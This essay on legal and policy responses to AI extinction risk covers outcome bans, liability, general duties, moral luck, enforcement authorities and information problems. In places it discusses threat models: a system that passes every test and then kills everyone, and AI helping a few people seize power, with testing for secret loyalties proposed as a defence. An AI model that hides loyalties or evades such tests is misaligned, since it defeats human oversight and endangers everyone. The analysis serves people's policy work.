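Scientists can sometimes calculate what would have happened without a rule. In 1987, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. *Ozone recovery* (Borenstein, 2009) describes a NASA simulation in which two-thirds of the layer would have vanished by 2065 without those limits. The result is credible because chemists understand the reaction and had already measured a hole over Antarctica. Nobody has a similarly reliable model of what an unregulated AI industry would do.

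Voters may be reluctant to pay for protection whose benefits they cannot see. Healy and Malhotra (2009) found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of damage. Yudkowsky (2006) quotes in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* the writer Nassim Taleb's complaint that history books "do not account for heroic preventive measures".

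Newer research is more encouraging. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) found in national surveys that a large majority of Americans wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less money for relief. They also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as others. They suggest that politicians get little credit for prevention because voters seldom hear about it.

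Living through a disaster may increase support for prevention less than one might expect. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) surveyed 2,618 Americans and found that those who had experienced natural disasters were no more willing than others to pay for preparedness. Information about costs and benefits did change people's minds. This is good news for a rule against human extinction, since no voter will have lived through an extinction. However, Bechtel and Mannino could tell people that a dam costing a few million dollars would prevent $20 million of flood damage, while an AI regulator has no such figure to offer.

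### The company that breaks no rule

Safety rules always miss some dangers, but ordinarily people can also sue after they are harmed. Shavell gives the example of a restaurant. Officials can easily check that it has sprinklers, but they cannot keep watching for oily rags in its storeroom. If the rags catch fire, customers can sue, and the owner usually cannot escape liability by showing that the restaurant met every regulation. Owners therefore have a reason to deal with dangers the regulations miss.

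Extinction removes this second layer. Suppose a company trains a system with slightly less computing power than the legal limit, passes every test, files every report and stays below the permitted level of risk. The system then kills everyone in a way nobody had predicted. The company has broken the outcome ban, but it followed every rule that anyone could have enforced. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that even sophisticated rules cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only once people use a system, and calls for more attention to liability and compensation afterwards. These would help with most harms from AI, but after extinction there would be no courts to impose them.

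A legislature could try to close the gap with a general duty, such as "no one may expose humanity to a serious risk of extinction". Britain has had a comparable duty since 1974, which requires employers to avoid exposing the public to risks from their work, as far as is reasonably practicable. In 1993, the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London for letting dangerous bacteria grow in its cooling towers, without requiring prosecutors to show that any passer-by had breathed them in.

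The objection to a broad duty is that people must be able to find out in advance what the law forbids. Otherwise they cannot obey it, and officials can use it against anyone they dislike. In 2015, the US Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with past convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges applying the clause had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. The court did not object to laws under which judges or juries decide whether a defendant's actual conduct created a substantial risk.

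American courts might therefore uphold a duty not to endanger humanity if it applied to what a company had done. The duty could still be unfair, because experts disagree so widely about the risk from AI that a company could study the question honestly and still not know whether its project was legal.

Legislators could reduce the unfairness by separating the duty from the punishment. A British safety inspector who finds a dangerous machine can order its owner to stop using it, and an owner who ignores the order commits a crime. Similarly, an AI regulator could order a company to halt based on the general duty, and courts would punish the company only if it defied the order. By then, the company would know exactly what it was forbidden to do.

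The California suit against the AI companies takes a similar approach. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs rely on a broad law but ask only for an order about future work.

This arrangement works only if the regulator hears about the danger in time. A legislature could add a duty to report any route to catastrophe that the existing rules do not cover, so that a company that noticed one and stayed silent would break a clear rule. It could also exempt companies that follow every rule from punishment, but not from an order to stop. But if neither the company nor the regulator sees the danger, a general duty would help no more than a narrow one.

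### Learning without the decisive case

Airline safety improved because investigators studied crashes and regulators changed the rules. Courts learn in a similar way. A judge deciding whether a ladder was defective knows how somebody fell off it, and later judges can adjust the rule when a different ladder fails.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for disasters that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential, because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". He added that people developed their institutions and their sense of danger by living through disasters such as epidemics, earthquakes and world wars. Those institutions and that sense of danger may be poor guides to a disaster that nobody survives.

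Regulators would have trouble correcting a limit on AI training, whether they set it too high or too low. They might not survive to lower a limit that was too high, and a limit that was too low would stop harmless projects without regulators ever seeing that they were harmless. Traffic engineers can try different speed limits on similar roads and count the crashes. An AI regulator could raise a limit in small steps, but could find the dangerous level directly only by reaching it.

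Smaller failures can provide some of the missing experience. Tran describes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision and officials watch for risks they had not predicted. Regulators can also study near misses and calculate how much worse they might have been, as nuclear analysts do.

Yudkowsky explains why people may draw the wrong lesson from small failures. People who live on flood plains tend to prepare only for floods as bad as the ones they remember. Dams prevent the regular small floods, so people feel safe and take fewer precautions. When a large flood comes, it does so much more damage that the average damage per year rises. In the same way, if companies contain a series of AI incidents, regulators may conclude that companies can contain any incident. People also learn lessons that are too specific. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American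 officials banned box-cutters from aircraft, but Yudkowsky thinks they missed the broader lesson to prepare for the unexpected.

### Blaming people who harmed no one

Many people feel that someone who causes a death deserves more blame than someone who only risks causing one. In a 1976 exchange, the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel gave the name "moral luck" to cases where our judgement of people depends on things they could not control.

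Nagel described a lorry driver who has neglected to check his brakes. If a child runs into the road and the driver cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for the death. He would have been just as negligent if no child had appeared, but he would have had much less to blame himself for. Nagel thought this was a real paradox, because people believe that nobody should be blamed for what they cannot control, yet if they applied that principle consistently, they could make few moral judgments.

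Williams considered a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that no bystander feels, and we would think less of him if he got over it too easily. Williams thought that what people cause is part of their lives, even when luck plays a role. If he is right, causing a disaster is morally different from risking one. A ban on extinction cannot reflect that difference, because courts can only ever punish people for risking extinction.

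David Lewis took a different view in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy. Dee kills his enemy, Dum misses, and the law punishes Dee much more harshly. Yet they are equally wicked and were equally dangerous, and society has as much reason to protect itself from one as from the other. Punishing success more severely does not improve deterrence either, because nobody who attempts a murder chooses separately whether to succeed.

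Lewis tried to justify punishing murder more severely than attempted murder by comparing the practice to a lottery. Suppose a court sentences everyone who attempts murder to draw a straw, and executes those who draw a short one. Somebody who gave the victim an 80% chance of dying draws from eight short straws and two long ones. The court could replace the straws with a re-enactment of the crime, and execute the criminal if the stand-in victim died. Or it could use the original crime as the draw and execute the criminal if the real victim died, which is how the law already works. If the lottery is just, so is the present system. Lewis doubted that it was just, but admitted that he did not understand why not.

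The law cannot run this lottery for extinction, because no court would be left to punish the losers. Anyone tried for risking extinction must have failed to cause it, and so would get the lighter sentence. Suppose a crime with an even chance of success brings 30 years in prison if it succeeds and six if it fails, for an average of 18. If no court can impose the 30-year sentence, only the six-year one is left. To keep the same average, the law would have to give 18 years to everybody who commits the crime. By Lewis's reasoning that would probably be fairer, because equally guilty people would receive equal sentences.

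Students at Pomona College, according to notes from a philosophy course there, suggested instead that what people succeed in doing determines what they are guilty of. Dee would then be a murderer and Dum would not, however similar their intentions. Lewis partly agrees. He says both men wronged their victims by putting them in danger, and Dee committed a further wrong by causing harm. Even on Lewis's view, then, someone who gambles with everybody's life wrongs eight billion people by putting them in danger.

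Judging people before the harm also protects them from hindsight. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, who asked volunteers whether a city had been negligent in not hiring someone to watch a drawbridge that could cause a flood. The instructions said that the city was negligent if the foreseeable probability of a flood was above 10%. Among volunteers who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood was too unlikely to require precautions, but 57% of those who also knew that a flood had occurred called the city negligent. Telling people to ignore hindsight made almost no difference.

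When a court tries somebody for risking extinction, the disaster has not happened, so the court cannot treat it as evidence that the risk was large. But the court might decide that the risk must have been small because everyone is still alive.

### Freedom and the power to stop everyone

A law that acts early will stop some harmless work and some that would have done a great deal of good. The people who lose most may never find out, because a patient who dies of a disease that AI could have cured cannot know which halted project would have led to the cure.

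About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would have prevented 1% of those deaths, each year of delay means 600,000 deaths that it would have prevented. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, a year of delay is still worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about one in 13,000. Governments can also lift a halt if they turn out to be wrong, but this would not help the people who died while it lasted. Even a mild slowdown can lead to claims of loss. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit over an alleged agreement among AI companies to slow down claim that it may have harmed paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press.

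Enforcement could also become more intrusive as technology improves. If the computing power needed to train a dangerous model fell by a factor of four each year, a project that needs 16,000 chips today would need about 16 after five years. Inspectors would then have to watch offices and universities as well as large data centres. Bostrom had a similar worry about molecular nanotechnology, which would not need rare materials or large factories that inspectors could easily find. In a later paper, from 2019, he imagined an extreme response in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Tracking chips from the factory onward would be much less intrusive, but it would work only while dangerous projects need specialised chips.

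The greatest danger comes from the enforcer. To stop every dangerous project, an authority has to be stronger than any company or state that might resist. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that respect for national sovereignty is not a legitimate excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk. But an authority that could overrule every state might take permanent control, or someone else might seize it and do the same. Courts could not enforce a ban on permanent disempowerment against the institution that had all the force.

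Suppose that extinction and permanent tyranny are equally bad, and that the chance of extinction without such an authority is 5%. If the authority cuts this to 1% but has a 3% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, the total risk of an irreversible disaster falls to about 4%, and creating it makes sense. If the chance of tyranny is 6%, the total risk rises to about 7%, and the world is better off without the authority. The choice therefore depends on the chances of extinction and tyranny, which nobody can estimate well.

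Governments have built some safeguards into existing international bodies, mostly by dividing power. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, but the UN Security Council decides whether to impose sanctions, and member states have to carry them out. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another. The treaty's executive council has 12 hours to block it by a three-quarters vote, and the inspected state can shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. No member has demanded such an inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997.

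An AI authority would need safeguards for its own systems too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who described how AI could help a few people seize power, recommend giving several independent bodies access to the most capable systems and testing those systems for secret loyalties. A legislature could also make the authority's powers expire unless legislators voted to renew them. This would protect better against a gradual drift towards tyranny than against an authority willing to ignore the expiry date.

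Safeguards also make an enforcer less reliable. Suppose three independent bodies must agree before the authority can use force, and each makes the right decision 90% of the time. All three will wrongly approve an unnecessary attack only once in 1,000 cases, but they will all approve a necessary one only 73% of the time. A treaty could ease this tradeoff by letting any one body order a brief pause while requiring all three to approve a longer halt or the use of force.

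### How much of the loss is about information

Some economists who study law argue that less is lost than it seems. Suppose a company's act has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm. A $10 million fine imposed only if the harm occurs costs the company $100,000 on average, the same as a $100,000 fine for the act itself. A company that can afford either fine therefore has the same reason to be careful.

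A court can measure the damage once harm has occurred, but if it acts earlier it must also estimate the probability of harm. If it thinks the probability is 10% when it is really 1%, the fine for the act is ten times too high. A fine for harm avoids this error because the court imposes it only when the harm occurs, however likely the court thought that was.

Shavell adds that punishing every dangerous act would overwhelm the courts, since most such acts hurt nobody. He thinks it plausible that the courts would have at least 1,000 times as many cases as they do under accident law. This objection matters much less for advanced AI, because only a few companies train the most capable models.

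The economists' argument also assumes that a company can be fined after the harm. This is impossible after extinction, so an inaccurate fine for the act may still be better than no fine. Even if courts somehow survived, a later penalty would make use of a company's knowledge only if the company knew how dangerous its project was. AI companies know more than regulators about their own systems, but they too have no reliable way to calculate the probability of extinction. A penalty can't provide that missing knowledge, so research into the risk may be more useful than a better-designed fine.

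Regulators can still do more to learn what companies do know. Shavell recommends larger rewards for insiders who report violations. An engineer whose shares in an AI company are worth millions would need a very large reward.

Better information would reduce many of the drawbacks of acting early. If regulators knew the true risk of each project, they could stop only the dangerous ones and show voters why. They could also close gaps in the rules without waiting for an accident. But information would not settle whether a lucky offender deserves as much punishment as an unlucky one. It could also make an enforcer more dangerous, since an authority that knew what every laboratory was doing would be harder to resist.

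### What an outcome ban can still do

A ban on extinction could help courts interpret narrower rules, even though nobody could enforce it afterwards. Suppose a law requires a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company trains two models with 6 × 10²⁵ operations each and combines them into one. Each is below the limit, but the total is above it. If the law states that its purpose is to prevent extinction, a judge has a better reason to treat the result as a single model. The stated purpose would help less in a criminal trial, where courts often resolve doubts about a law's meaning in the defendant's favour.

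The ban would also give courts the underlying crime they need for charges of attempt or conspiracy. As with omnicide, murder laws would already cover most such plots, but a conviction for attempted extinction would more accurately describe what the plotters tried to do.

The ban could also require regulators to update the narrower rules whenever those rules no longer serve its purpose. A court might turn a broad aim into a specific duty, as the Supreme Court of the Netherlands did in 2019. It relied on the state's general duty to protect life when it ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The judges could choose that figure because climate scientists and governments broadly agreed on how much rich countries needed to cut. Experts on AI have no similar agreement about where to set a limit, so a court would struggle to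 choose one. It could more easily enforce a deadline for the regulator to review the limit and publish its reasons.
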